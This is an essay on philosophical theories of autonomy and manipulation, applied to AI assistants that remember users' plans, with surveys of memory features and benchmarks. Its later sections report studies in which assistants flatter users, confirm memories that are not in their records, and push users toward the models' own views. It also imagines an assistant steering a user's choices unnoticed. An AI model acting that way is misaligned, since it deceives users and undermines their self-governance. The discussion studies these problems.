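- **Grace** wakes with a whole new set of values, policies and plans, which technicians implanted overnight along with matching false memories. She seems to remember deciding to become a vet and completing two years of training. She goes on to qualify and practices for twenty years.

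The table gives each theory's verdict on whether these people govern themselves in living as they do. Verdicts marked "inferred" follow, or seem to follow, from the theory, but its defenders have not stated them about the case or a closely similar one.

| | Snapshot theory | Plan-structure view | Negative historical theory | Positive historical theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beth, first morning** | Yes | Not across the change (inferred) | No | No |
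| **Beth, ten years later** | Yes (inferred) | Yes, since the change (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Yes, if she has taken responsibility (inferred) |
| **Irene, steered slowly** | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |
| **Simon, converted** | Yes (inferred) | Not across the change (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |
| **Grace, after twenty years** | Yes (inferred) | Yes, since the change (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Yes, if she has taken responsibility (inferred) |

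The snapshot theory here is Frankfurt's, the negative theory is Mele's, and the positive theory is Fischer and Ravizza's. The plan-structure view is Bratman's model of self-governance over time, with no added condition about origins. Of the stated verdicts, only Mele's is directly about autonomy. Frankfurt was discussing responsibility when he said that a manipulator's victim can act from a new character. Fischer and Ravizza were also discussing responsibility in their verdict on Mary, which the table extends to Beth.

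Mele points out that a positive condition could also require only that a person has acted at least once before. Beth, Irene and Simon all meet this condition, so it would not change the verdicts on them.

### Beth, Simon and Grace

On Frankfurt's theory, Beth governs herself on the first morning because she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her love of philosophy. Cyr reports that Manuel Vargas takes a similar position on responsibility. In Vargas's version, Beth is responsible for what she does during the one day she has evil values, even though she is herself again the next.

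Snapshot theorists don't all have to agree. Matheson considers a version of one of Mele's cases, in which a kind woman wakes with a serial killer's values but keeps her own memories. He argues that she would be horrified, not merely surprised, and that her memories could not explain how she had become a killer. He concludes that her psychology is too incoherent for the killing to be her own. The brainwashed philosopher is a harder case for Matheson, because she tells herself that she grew tired of her old way of life, which can happen to people.

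On the plan-structure view, Beth may govern herself during the morning considered on its own. But her work that morning neither carries out nor revises the plans around which she had organized her life. She therefore does not govern herself across the change, or does so only to the extent that some of her plans, such as keeping her job, survive. The same would be true if a stroke had altered her values.

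Ten years later, the historical theorists' verdicts become less certain. Cyr describes Mele's own continuation of the story, in which the brainwashers left alone what Beth had always valued most. After a year, she embraces her implanted values because they support it. Mele thinks she can then be responsible for acting on them. Cyr asks why she could not embrace them on the first morning, and suggests that a year's experience of the new life may make the difference.

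If so, the plan-structure view can help explain why. In a year Beth can make decisions, carry them out and discover what sort of life they lead to. But in Mele's version she also has an older value by which to judge the new ones. If the brainwashers had replaced all her values, a historical theorist might doubt that living by the new ones for any length of time would be enough. Fischer and Ravizza's condition raises a similar doubt about Beth as described in the table, since it is unclear whether she can take responsibility for her new way of making choices without knowing about the brainwashing.

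Historical theorists can usually be more generous to Simon. Mele's principle excludes only changes that manipulators bring about, and Simon can probably still use the practical reasoning for which he took responsibility long ago. But Marcela Herdova, whom Cyr discusses, argues that sudden conversions are relevantly like manipulation. She uses L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences to argue that a person cannot rationally choose a major change in his values for the reasons that would justify it, presumably because he cannot fully appreciate those reasons until he has changed. On her view, Simon had no more control over his new values than Beth had over hers, so if Beth is not responsible for her extra work, he deserves no credit for repaying the money. Cyr compromises by giving Simon some credit, but less than a man who had gradually made himself honest.

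The plan-structure view also gives the same verdict on Simon and Beth. This may seem unfair to Simon, since most of us see his good deed as more his own than Beth's evenings in the office. A general policy of following his conscience would not set him apart, because Beth could have had the same policy, and her conscience now tells her to work. If Simon had spent years trying to become honest, his conversion could continue that effort, but then it would not be a complete break.

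A defender can say that we react differently because someone wronged Beth. Michael McKenna, following Arpaly, suggests that we can recognize that the brainwashers violated her autonomy without concluding that she is not responsible afterward. This explains part of our reaction, but probably not all of it. If Simon changed because he understood what he had done to his victims, he was responding to a reason, while Beth was not, even if we ignore the wrong that the dean did her. But we can use this difference only if we ask what caused the change.

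Grace's memories fit her new values and plans, so Matheson would probably not object to her. When he adds matching false memories to the story of the kind woman who becomes a killer, he finds no good reason to deny that she is responsible. He also argues that the killer would be a different person from the woman who went to bed. On Derek Parfit's theory of identity, a person survives only if more than half of the psychological connections that normally hold from day to day remain. If Grace is also a different person from the woman she was before, the technicians replaced that woman rather than giving her a new life.

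On the plan-structure view, Grace's first morning differs greatly from her later life. She thinks she is beginning the third year of her training, but she is not carrying out an earlier decision of her own, because nobody made that decision. Twenty years later this hardly matters, because she really has finished her training, opened a practice and kept promises to her clients. McKenna describes a similar pair of women. A god creates one in an instant, with false memories of thirty years, and the other reaches exactly the same state by living through thirty years. He finds it arbitrary to hold only the second responsible. On the plan-structure view, the two do differ in how much they have governed their lives up to that point, but the difference shrinks as the first woman makes and carries out plans of her own.

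Simon's change has an innocent cause but leaves his plans disconnected. Irene's plans stay connected, although somebody repeatedly interfered with her. We therefore cannot infer that a person's plans are connected because nobody manipulated her, or that nobody manipulated her because her plans are connected.

### Can steering leave a person in charge?

Irene's case is harder for the plan-structure view to explain than Beth's or Grace's. Beth's plans are disrupted, and Grace has twenty years in which nobody interferes with her. Irene never has such a period, because her uncle helps choose every new direction her career takes.

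A defender could accept that she governs herself. McKenna calls this sort of answer a hard-line reply. He has in mind arguments in which a manipulated person meets some theory's conditions for responsibility but does not seem responsible, and in which nothing relevant is supposed to distinguish her from an ordinary person whose actions were determined by earlier events. A hard-line reply denies that the manipulation made her any less responsible, whereas a soft-line reply points to a relevant difference between her and the ordinary person.

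*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) develops a soft-line reply to Pereboom's case of moment-to-moment manipulation. A plan-structure theorist can also take a soft line on that case, because the manipulated person's earlier decisions do not lead to later ones. But Irene's earlier decisions do lead to her later ones, so in her case the theorist has to take a hard line or change the theory.

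McKenna recommends the hard line wherever possible, because someone can in principle describe a manipulator who brings about whatever conditions a theory sets. This includes the conditions set by historical theories. In Pereboom's third case, others strongly indoctrinate a person throughout childhood and youth, and we can suppose that this upbringing meets those conditions too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer grants that the people in Pereboom's first three cases are responsible but denies that they are blameworthy.

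It is also easier to take a hard line when a case resembles ordinary life, as Irene's does. Suppose that the weather on the day of an interview, or a remark she overheard on a bus, had tipped each of her choices. We would still say that she had made her own career, since small accidents settle many close decisions. If such accidents don't prevent her from governing herself, perhaps her uncle's messages don't either, and her plans are still her own even though he has treated her badly.

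This is more convincing about responsibility than about autonomy. Two people can both be fully responsible for the same thing, as in Frankfurt's example of two people who each flick a switch. If Irene's company evicts a family unfairly, she and her uncle may both be fully to blame. But it is harder to see how two people could both fully govern the same career. Unlike the weather, Irene's uncle had a plan for her, which he formed when she was twenty-five and carried out over fifteen years. By the plan-structure view's own standards, he governed the direction of her career at least as well as she did. A hard-liner can answer that he controlled only how she helped tenants, not whether she did. That seems true, but it means she governed less of her career than she believes.

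#### Requiring responsiveness to reasons

Bratman's surgeon case suggests another reply, that a person's plans must respond to reasons. Irene's plans meet this requirement. Her uncle has not made her unable to reconsider, and he acts only when she thinks the reasons leave the choice open. She would have refused a job she knew was bad for tenants, and she would resign tomorrow if she found that the company mistreated them.

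Matheson describes a similar case about a single action. Harry regularly robs banks, and a hypnotist gets him to rob one more by making reasons he already has more salient. Matheson judges that Harry is responsible, noting that a motivational poster could have had the same effect. Harry may respond to reasons equally well in either case, so this requirement cannot distinguish the hypnotist from the poster, just as it cannot distinguish Irene's uncle from the weather.

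We could require instead that Irene would keep her plans if she learned how she came to have them. If she would abandon her career on learning about the messages, she keeps it only because she doesn't know about them. This requirement is promising, but it closely resembles Christman's test of alienation, and it would turn the plan-structure view into a historical theory.

#### Adding a historical clause

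A more direct remedy is a clause that rules out interference like the uncle's, but it is hard to formulate. Mele's most exact principle does not cover Irene, because it applies only when very recent manipulation has suddenly and radically transformed a person's values. That doesn't imply that Irene is autonomous, because the principle is meant to state only one set of circumstances in which a person is not responsible.

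Another of Mele's cases suggests that he might object to what the uncle does. Mele imagines that manipulators give kind values overnight to Mike, a badly behaved little boy. The principle does not apply to Mike, because he is too young to have long-standing values for which he is responsible. Mele is still very reluctant to hold him responsible for being kind to a playmate the next day, because manipulators implanted the values and Mike would have had no chance of acting kindly without the manipulation. Irene might likewise have had no chance of ending up at her uncle's company without his messages.

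But Mele does not think every hidden influence excuses a person. In an example Cyr quotes, Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months, and he usually resists his daily urges. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him another urge of the usual strength, and he gives in. Mele finds it plausible that Carl is responsible, provided he is responsible when he gives in to his usual urges. Each of the uncle's messages affects Irene about as much as this one affects Carl, but together they change the direction of her career.

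The clause would therefore have to specify how much influence is too much. Cyr raises this problem for Mele with a series of cases that begins with Carl's urge and ends with brainwashing like Beth's. It would be strange if people were fully responsible up to some point in the series and not responsible at all beyond it. Cyr thinks responsibility diminishes gradually, and a clause about autonomy could work the same way. The more of Irene's career we can explain by her uncle's aims, the less autonomous she would be in pursuing it.

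Ishtiyaque Haji's historical condition depends more on what an influence does to a person's abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's values must arise in ways that help them assess those values and leave them free not to act on them. A child whose parents beat sweetness into her does not have authentic values, because this holds back her ability to develop. But Irene's uncle leaves her abilities intact, so the condition might not rule out what he does.

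To treat the uncle's message differently from Irene's mood, a plan-structure theorist has to consider origins, even though the uncle interferes within her chain of plans and not before its first member. The view can take account of how one plan leads to the next. If the uncle had planted each new plan in her mind, none would have developed from the one before, and we could count that break against her autonomy. But her plan to help tenants does lead her to look for jobs, compare them and narrow them down to two. The message only settles a choice that her mood might have settled otherwise, so we can distinguish the two only by who or what produced the final push.

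#### Irene's own policies about influence

The most promising reply appeals to what Irene has decided about influence. Suppose she has a policy of giving no weight to feelings that other people have secretly produced in her. This is a self-governing policy in Bratman's sense, since it concerns what she treats as a reason. Every time one of the messages tips her choice, she fails to follow this policy. She isn't being inconsistent, because she doesn't know about the messages, much as a driver with a broken speedometer can exceed a speed limit he intends to keep. But she still isn't acting as she planned, and a plan-structure theorist can count that against her self-governance.

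This explains why consent matters so much. If Irene had asked her uncle to use her moods whenever she couldn't choose between two jobs, the same messages would help carry out her own plan. It also explains why some unnoticed influences don't bother us. For example, few people have a policy against letting sunshine cheer them up before an interview.

But the reply works only for people who have such policies. Even if someone very trusting has never thought about hidden influence, her uncle's steering seems no better. We could say she has an unspoken policy because she would object if she found out, but being disposed to object isn't the same as having a policy. A patient manipulator could also change the policy first, gradually making Irene more relaxed about influence until she sincerely thought it didn't matter where her feelings came from. If he did this without breaking any of her plans,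 the reply would no longer apply to her.

It also makes origins matter to a limited extent. Whether Irene is living by her policy depends on where her feelings came from, so two people with the same policy could differ in autonomy just because somebody had manipulated one of them. A strictly ahistorical theory rules this out. Origins matter to Irene's autonomy because she has decided that they do, not because a theorist has decided which origins are acceptable. They would not affect the autonomy of someone who had made no such decision.

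### Whether the middle position collapses

Critics might argue that the plan-structure view is really a snapshot theory. If plans matter because of how they tend to organize a life, Grace has everything she needs when she wakes on the first morning, and we have no reason to look at any other time. Matheson can answer the charge that his own theory contains a "backdoor historical condition" by saying that false memories would do as well as true ones. A plan-structure theorist cannot give this answer, because on her view a false memory of a decision is no substitute for having made it.

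The plan-structure theorist must therefore give up the idea that a person's autonomy depends only on what that person is like now, which is a real loss. McKenna thinks the main attraction of theories that leave out history is a similar idea about responsibility, that we should judge mature adults by what they do and what they are like, not by how they became that way. She can still ignore how Grace acquired her first plans, but not whether Grace made the decisions she remembers.

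Other critics think the view is a weak historical theory, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Bratman's. If they mean only that the view takes the past into account, they are right, but that isn't a problem for it. The criticism is more serious if the reasons for caring about connections with the past turn out to be reasons for caring about origins.

One natural explanation of why it is bad for Beth to lose her old plans is that she had worked out her priorities for herself, so the brainwashers destroyed something she had made. But suppose an earlier dean had secretly implanted those priorities ten years before, and she had lived by them ever since. If that makes the second brainwashing a smaller loss to her autonomy, then the origins of her priorities matter. A plan-structure theorist has to say that the loss is equal, because it breaks the same ten years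 of connected decisions. This is fairly plausible, since by then she would have had friends, habits and half-finished projects that depended on those priorities, wherever they came from.

If the same theorist denies that Irene governs herself because of how her uncle influenced her, the theorist can no longer claim to ignore origins. The view becomes a historical theory, though not a weak one, since it requires both connected plans and acceptable influences. To keep the middle position, the theorist has to accept that a sufficiently patient manipulator can produce a self-governed life.

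She could avoid this conclusion by claiming only that connected plans are part of what makes a life self-governed. Irene would then not be a counterexample, because her career has the right connections and she may lack something else. But a historical theorist can accept everything this weaker view claims about plans, so it would no longer compete with historical theories.

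## What an assistant with conversation memory could track

An AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations could observe part of how a person's plans develop over months. Whether this would reveal anything about her autonomy depends on which theory is correct, because assessing autonomy requires a different kind of record under each family of theories.

On a snapshot theory, only a person's present state of mind matters, so a profile of what she wants now might be enough. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) already uses profiles this way to study how readily assistants agree with users. It gives a model a one-paragraph description of someone and no conversation history, to imitate an assistant that has just loaded a user's profile. But a list of preferences would not be enough for Frankfurt's theory, which also depends on which desires a person wants to be moved by. An entry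 such as "likes red wine but is trying to cut down" would begin to capture this, unlike "likes red wine" alone.

A plan-structure view needs a dated log of what the person planned, what she changed and what she actually did.

Applying a historical theory requires evidence of how a person's traits arose, which conversations rarely contain. Beth, whose dean had her brainwashed, would sincerely tell an assistant that she had grown tired of her old way of life. Irene could not mention her uncle's subliminal messages, because she never noticed them. An assistant could invite a user to take Christman's test by reflecting on how one of her traits arose, but it could not tell her the trait's true history.

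Many memory systems replace an old entry when a new one contradicts it. Suppose two men's profiles both say "training as a carpenter". One man has been training for three years, while the other gave up medicine yesterday, for the eleventh time. If the assistant overwrote each earlier entry, nobody can use the profiles to tell the men apart. This doesn't matter to a snapshot theorist, who considers the old entries irrelevant, and it matters little to a historical theorist, because those entries said hardly anything about origins. But a plan-structure theorist needs the old entries to distinguish the two men.

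### Six months of one person's plans

Elena, an invented user, works as a bookkeeper and talks to an assistant about many things. These are the eight entries that concern her plans:

| Date | What Elena writes | What the assistant could record |
|---|---|---|
| **8 January** | It would be lovely to live by the sea one day. | A wish |
| **15 January** | She has decided to open a bicycle repair shop by September, and asks what to do first. | A plan with a deadline |
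| **2 February** | She will rent a unit on Mill Street if it costs less than £900 a month. | A smaller plan that serves the first, with a condition |
| **20 February** | The landlord wants £1,200, so she is looking elsewhere. | The condition failed. She drops the unit and keeps the plan for a shop. |
| **14 March** | She has enrolled in an evening course for bicycle mechanics. | A step toward the shop, by her own account |
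| **10 April** | She asks for help with her homework on building wheels. | Evidence that she is taking the course |
| **6 May** | Her cousin Paul suggested a repair van. She has decided on a van instead of a shop, because it needs no rent. | A revision, with her reason |
| **24 June** | She asks for help with a letter accepting a bookkeeping job at a hotel on the coast. | A possible break, with no stated reason |

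To produce the right-hand column, the assistant first has to tell intentions from wishes. Elena's choice of words is weak evidence, since people often say they are going to learn Italian and never think about it again. The functions Bratman assigns to plans are a better guide. On 15 January, Elena treats the question of what to do as settled and starts looking for means. She does neither in her remark about the sea. If she had never mentioned the shop again, the assistant would have had to reconsider whether the shop was ever a plan.

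Next, the assistant has to work out which plans serve which others. This is harder, because people seldom state their most general plans. Elena never says she wants to repair bicycles for a living. If that was her aim, the van is a new means to it. If she mainly wanted a shop of her own where people would drop in, she gives up most of her plan by choosing the van. The assistant can record both readings, or ask her which is right.

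The conditions on a plan are easier to record and very informative. Elena planned to rent the unit only if it was cheap enough, so turning it down because the rent was too high followed her plan. An assistant that stored only "wants to rent on Mill Street" would wrongly conclude she had changed her mind.

When Elena revises a plan, the assistant should keep the old version, the new one, the date and any reason she gave. It should also label its own guesses. If it writes in June that she has lost interest in bicycles and doesn't mark this as a guess, a later reader of the log might think she said it.

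Finally, the assistant has to check whether she follows through. Her homework in April is better evidence of this than her announcement in March, because she probably wouldn't need help with wheel building unless she were taking the course. But the log doesn't show whether she ever looked for a van.

The whole log is consistent with an innocent history in which the landlord asked the market rent and Paul, who likes vans, made a sensible suggestion. Elena discovered during the course that she disliked repairing things alone in the evenings. Then she spent a weekend on the coast, saw an advertisement for the job and remembered how much she had always wanted to live there.

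The log fits a history of manipulation just as well. In this version, Paul, who owns the hotel, decided in January to get Elena to keep its books. He paid the landlord to quote a high rent, then recommended a van so that she wouldn't sign a lease anywhere else. In June he arranged for a stranger to tell her, falsely, that the town was about to ban mobile repairs, and he made sure she saw the advertisement. Elena typed the same words to her assistant. A historical theorist would want to know which history is true, but even a carefully kept log wouldn't show that.

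The plan-structure view doesn't require the assistant to discover Paul's motives, but it does require information missing from the log. Elena may have abandoned the van in June, which would break with her old plan, or she may have taken the job for a year to pay for the van, which would serve that plan. The assistant may be able to find out which by asking her, but she could not tell it about Paul's scheme.

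### Formal models of commitment

In the 1980s, computer scientists began building models of planning on Bratman's theory in order to design artificial agents that could act sensibly with limited time to think. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack, describes a design in which an agent's existing plans filter out conflicting options, unless a second mechanism flags them as important enough to consider anyway. If Elena worked like this, she would ignore an ordinary job advertisement but consider an extraordinary one.

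Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a logical definition of commitment in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). An agent has a persistent goal that something be the case if:

1. the agent has the goal that it will be true later,
2. the agent believes that it isn't true now, and
3. the agent will not give up the goal before coming to believe either that it is true or that it never will be.

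This describes a rather fanatical planner, so Cohen and Levesque added a version in which the goal depends on a further condition. The agent may then also give up the goal if it comes to believe that the condition no longer holds. Elena's plan for the unit on Mill Street was of this kind. A shop was never her persistent goal by the strict definition, because she gave it up in May although she hadn't opened one and didn't think it impossible. She may have had the goal only while a shop seemed the best way to work with bicycles.

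Under the third clause, whether Elena had a persistent goal in January depends partly on what she did afterward, but not on where the goal came from. So the definition is neither present-state nor historical. An assistant could not confirm on 15 January that Elena had such a goal; it could only find out later that she hadn't.

In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three strategies for deciding when to drop an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it still has the corresponding goal.

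An assistant that expected Elena to be single-minded would treat her letter in June as a lapse, unless she had learned that the van was impossible. That standard is too strict for people, who often have good reasons to drop plans that could still succeed. Open-minded commitment is closer to how people live, but it is very permissive. The man who wants to be a doctor on odd days and a carpenter on even days could satisfy it, since he drops each intention only when he no longer has the goal behind it.

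These models also assume that the agent's goals and beliefs are known. A program can look up its own intentions, but an assistant has to infer Elena's from what she tells it. The models are therefore more useful for listing what to look for than for inferring it.

### What the main assistants remember

In late 2026, the main assistants keep something between a profile and a log. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, an older version of ChatGPT's memory stores a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process of that name, which combines many conversations into the current set of memories, partly to keep them up to date. For example, a memory that the user will visit Singapore in July can later become a memory that she did.

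That change is useful to someone who wants dinner near home in August. But if the assistant makes it only because the date has passed, it records that the user went without any evidence that she did. If she canceled the trip and never mentioned it, the new entry is false and hides her change of plan. A log would record that she planned to go in July and hadn't yet said whether she did.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the assistant Claude saves memory as separate topics during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can start from the new date. Microsoft says its assistant Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated details. Both practices save people from repeating themselves. But if Copilot merged Elena's plans for a shop and a van into "interested in a bicycle repair business",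 it would lose her revision in May.

In November 2026 Google added a page called Memory summary to its assistant Gemini. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the page sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as relationships and work. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) calls it "a snapshot view", and it is also a snapshot in the philosophers' sense, since it shows a present state. But users can also see the history of changes to what Gemini remembers, and OpenAI offers a version history of saved memories on some plans.

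These histories are closer to what a plan-structure view requires, but the record can change when the person hasn't changed her mind. Someone may delete "vegetarian" because she has started eating meat, or because she was only asking about recipes for a guest. The entry disappears either way, so to be useful as a log, the history would have to distinguish changes of mind from corrections of mistaken entries.

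Old conversations preserve much of what summaries leave out. If Elena had a paid plan, she could ask Claude to search her past chats for everything she had said about bicycles, and it would link to the originals. The evidence is then lost for good only when somebody deletes the chats or they expire. Microsoft says it keeps Copilot conversation history for 18 months, except in work and school accounts. That would cover Elena's six months, but not the twelve years someone spent in the family firm without reconsidering.

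Connected apps can provide better evidence of follow-through than conversation does. Google lets users in the United States connect Gemini to their email, calendar, photos and search history, among other things. A receipt for a set of tools or a photograph of a van would show that Elena had done more than talk, but it wouldn't show why, since she might have bought the tools for a friend. According to Google's description of the system, a user's emails and photos often exceed by orders of magnitude what the model can read at one time, even with room for a million tokens, or pieces of words. Another process has to select and condense the material first, and it could easily leave out the one email in which somebody gave up a plan.

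Privacy settings also create gaps. By default, Claude does not store topics such as a user's health, religion or politics, though many of the most serious changes in people's lives concern these topics. If Mary, whose view of abortion a surgeon reversed, used Claude with this setting, its memory would probably contain neither her old view nor her new one. ChatGPT's memory does not include temporary chats, so a user might settle on a plan in one and seem to abandon it later without explanation. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, the memories it produced remain, so Claude might remember that she wants to move abroad but lose the condition she gave, "if I get divorced".

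Even without gaps, such a record is an interpretation. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) discusses a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the user pastes in a "memory log" that software assembled from remarks across months of chats. Gaertner objects that such a log records less what the user said than "what a system decided you meant". This matters particularly for plans, because an assistant that records a wish as a plan may later conclude that the user broke a commitment they never made.

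### Tests of memory for changing preferences

PrefEval and LongMemEval, two tests from 2025, helped set the pattern for later work. PrefEval, by Siyan Zhao and colleagues, measures whether a model follows a preference the user stated earlier without being reminded of it. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10 percent of the time. LongMemEval, by Di Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about long series of conversations, including some about facts the user later updated. *PERMA* (2026) gives the length of these series as 115,000 to over 1.5 million tokens.

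PersonaMem, by Bowen Jiang and colleagues, is the most relevant of the three. It uses simulated people whose circumstances and tastes change over up to 60 conversations. It tests whether a model can identify a person's latest preference, how that preference developed and why it changed. The leading models of early 2025 answered about half of all its multiple-choice questions correctly.

Assistants have improved since then. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives figures from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT. Between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT's score rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent for recalling facts, from 55.3 to 71.3 percent for following preferences, and from 52.2 to 75.1 percent on questions whose right answer depends on the passage of time. But an assistant could do well on this last test by staying up to date, even if it forgot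 all the user's earlier plans.

Newer tests put more emphasis on change. According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), earlier ones hardly examined what happens when users update, correct or withdraw information. Its test, Memora, includes recommendations that depend on how a user's tastes have developed, such as suggesting *The Grand Budapest Hotel* to someone who has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films. *AMemGym* (2026) simulates users whose circumstances change along a preset path, so the right answer at each stage is known, and finds shortcomings in several kinds of memory system. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations with expert-checked memories and finds that models struggle with drifting preferences and with things users only imply. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), even capable models do markedly worse as conversations get longer and users express their preferences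 less directly. Since people often revise plans gradually and without saying so, these weaknesses would affect a log of plans more than a list of favorite foods.

*When Context Changes* (2026) has the most useful result for tracking plans. It tests a model on 1,200 artificial dialogues in which a user states preferences and then replaces some of them one to six times. In half of the dialogues, the user later says she is "still thinking about" an old choice when comparing options. This remark is meant only as a reminder, so the correct answer is still her latest explicit choice. After a single replacement, the model answered correctly in 88 of 120 dialogues without the remark, but in only 25 of 120 with it.

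This failure is partly excusable, because the question doesn't rule out that the later remark is a change of mind. A human listener might also wonder whether someone who is still thinking about the old option has really decided against it. But to track plans, an assistant has to distinguish lingering thoughts about an old option from a change of mind. Someone who has settled on a van may often think wistfully about a shop without giving up the plan.

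All these tests measure something a good log would require. But apart from PersonaMem's questions about how and why preferences changed, they mostly count an answer as correct if it fits what the user wants now, so an assistant could do very well with only a record of each user's current preferences. A test for the plan-structure view would also need questions about which plan a new one replaced, whether it served the same larger aim, and whether the person had done what she said she would.

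### Agreement and influence

An assistant that records a person's plans may also change them through its responses. Researchers have mostly studied this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or its own judgment. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) constructs conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then checks whether the model later gives the wrong answer. Across three memory systems and five models, sycophancy was worse when the model used a memory system than when it simply read the earlier conversation.

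Much of the harm came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation. One remedy *Recalling Too Well* proposes is to include the assistant's turns in that step, which suggests that the memory systems had kept the user's mistake and lost the assistant's correction. Including the assistant's turns would also improve a log of plans. If the assistant had warned Elena in February that few repair shops survive their first year, a log of only her remarks would omit a possible explanation for the change in May.

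Other studies find a less uniform effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was bad at building profiles. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on five datasets. Models with more information about the user generally offered more emotional validation. They also became more likely to challenge the user's assumptions when acting as advisers, but as social peers they gave up their own position more easily if the user objected. Someone who discusses her plans with an assistant as if it were a friend may therefore hear her latest idea repeated back, and become surer of it than she would have been alone.

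An assistant can even add false history to the record by agreeing with a user. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that test whether an assistant will confirm a memory that isn't in its records. Suppose Elena writes in June that she has been planning since the winter to work in a hotel, and the assistant agrees. The record then makes her life look more connected than it was, because she seems to be carrying out an old plan when in January she only wished to do it.

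Assistants can also push people toward the assistants' own views. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compared how models responded when users asked them to argue for one side of a question and when users asked for help with a real decision on the same topic. When giving advice, the models paid less attention to the user's stated preference, and their own opinions had more influence. This difference was not due to a lack of ability, since every model could argue faithfully for either side when asked, whatever its own position.

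Like Irene's uncle, an assistant might favor one option each time Elena thought two equally good. These small pushes could add up while her plans stayed connected, and a plan-structure theorist would find no reason for concern in the log. But the assistant's influence is the one kind of cause that occurs in the conversation itself. If the original chats survive, someone could check whether the assistant proposed the van before Paul did, and whether it described the shop fairly. This wouldn't prove that Elena chose the van because of the assistant's advice, but it would give a historical theorist much better evidence than usual. The assistant is a poor judge of its own influence, so a person or another program should check.

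### What to do about an apparent break

When Elena asks for help with her letter in June, the assistant may notice that the job doesn't fit her plan for a van. This is different from holding her to the plan, which would mean refusing to write the letter or arguing for bicycles until she gave in. Even on Bratman's account, the older plan has only modest weight against a new decision, and Elena should be the one to weigh them. The log also doesn't show whether the van still matters to her. She may have revised her plan for good reasons that she never thought to tell the assistant.

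Ulysses's crew were entitled to ignore his pleas only because he had told them to. A user might ask an assistant to refuse to help her contact a former partner, however much she begs. That instruction gives the assistant some authority to refuse, which an old plan she had merely mentioned would not. Bratman would still count the result as self-management rather than self-governance while the refusal lasts.

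The assistant could say nothing and write the letter. This respects her latest decision and is clearly right for small matters, since nobody wants to explain to an assistant why they had soup instead of the burrito they had planned. It is also right if she has already given her reason or asked the assistant not to bring the subject up. ChatGPT has a setting for such requests, which reduces mentions of an item without deleting its source. But saying nothing can do her a disservice if she has forgotten something she cares about, such as a deposit she paid on a van.

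A reminder would supply that information, and it is most clearly helpful when the user asked for it in advance. If Daniel, who resolved to drink only one glass of wine, had asked for a message at nine o'clock, the message would help him carry out his own plan. An unrequested reminder is more delicate, because "you said in May that you wanted a van" can sound like an accusation of inconsistency. It can also come at a terrible moment, for example if someone who has just ended an engagement asks about apartments and the assistant mentions the wedding. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* warns that Gemini may struggle with timing and nuance, particularly regarding relationships.

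In Elena's case, the assistant would probably do best to write the letter and ask one question, such as whether the hotel job replaces the van or comes before it. Unlike a reminder, this question presents a change of plan as one of two ordinary possibilities, and her answer would supply information the log lacks. If she says the job will pay for the van, her plans are still connected. If she says she has changed her mind, the assistant can record that and any reason she gives, keep the earlier entry, and help her with the move.

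An assistant can also ask too many questions. Plans are useful partly because they let people stop deliberating, and an assistant that kept asking whether Elena was sure would reopen matters she had settled. Users may also find such questions intrusive. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) treats deciding when a stored preference applies as a separate problem, since many preferences are relevant only to some requests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) approaches a similar problem by showing people responses that use memory in different ways and training a model on which ones they prefer. This could help an assistant learn when a question is welcome. But people may prefer an assistant that never questions a new plan, even if they would later have been glad of the question, so their immediate preferences are an imperfect guide to what helps them govern themselves over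 time.

It would be better to let users decide in advance which changes of mind the assistant should ask about. Elena could tell it to ask about any change that affects her savings or where she lives, and otherwise to leave her alone. She would then have a policy about her own changes of mind, and the assistant would help her follow it by asking.
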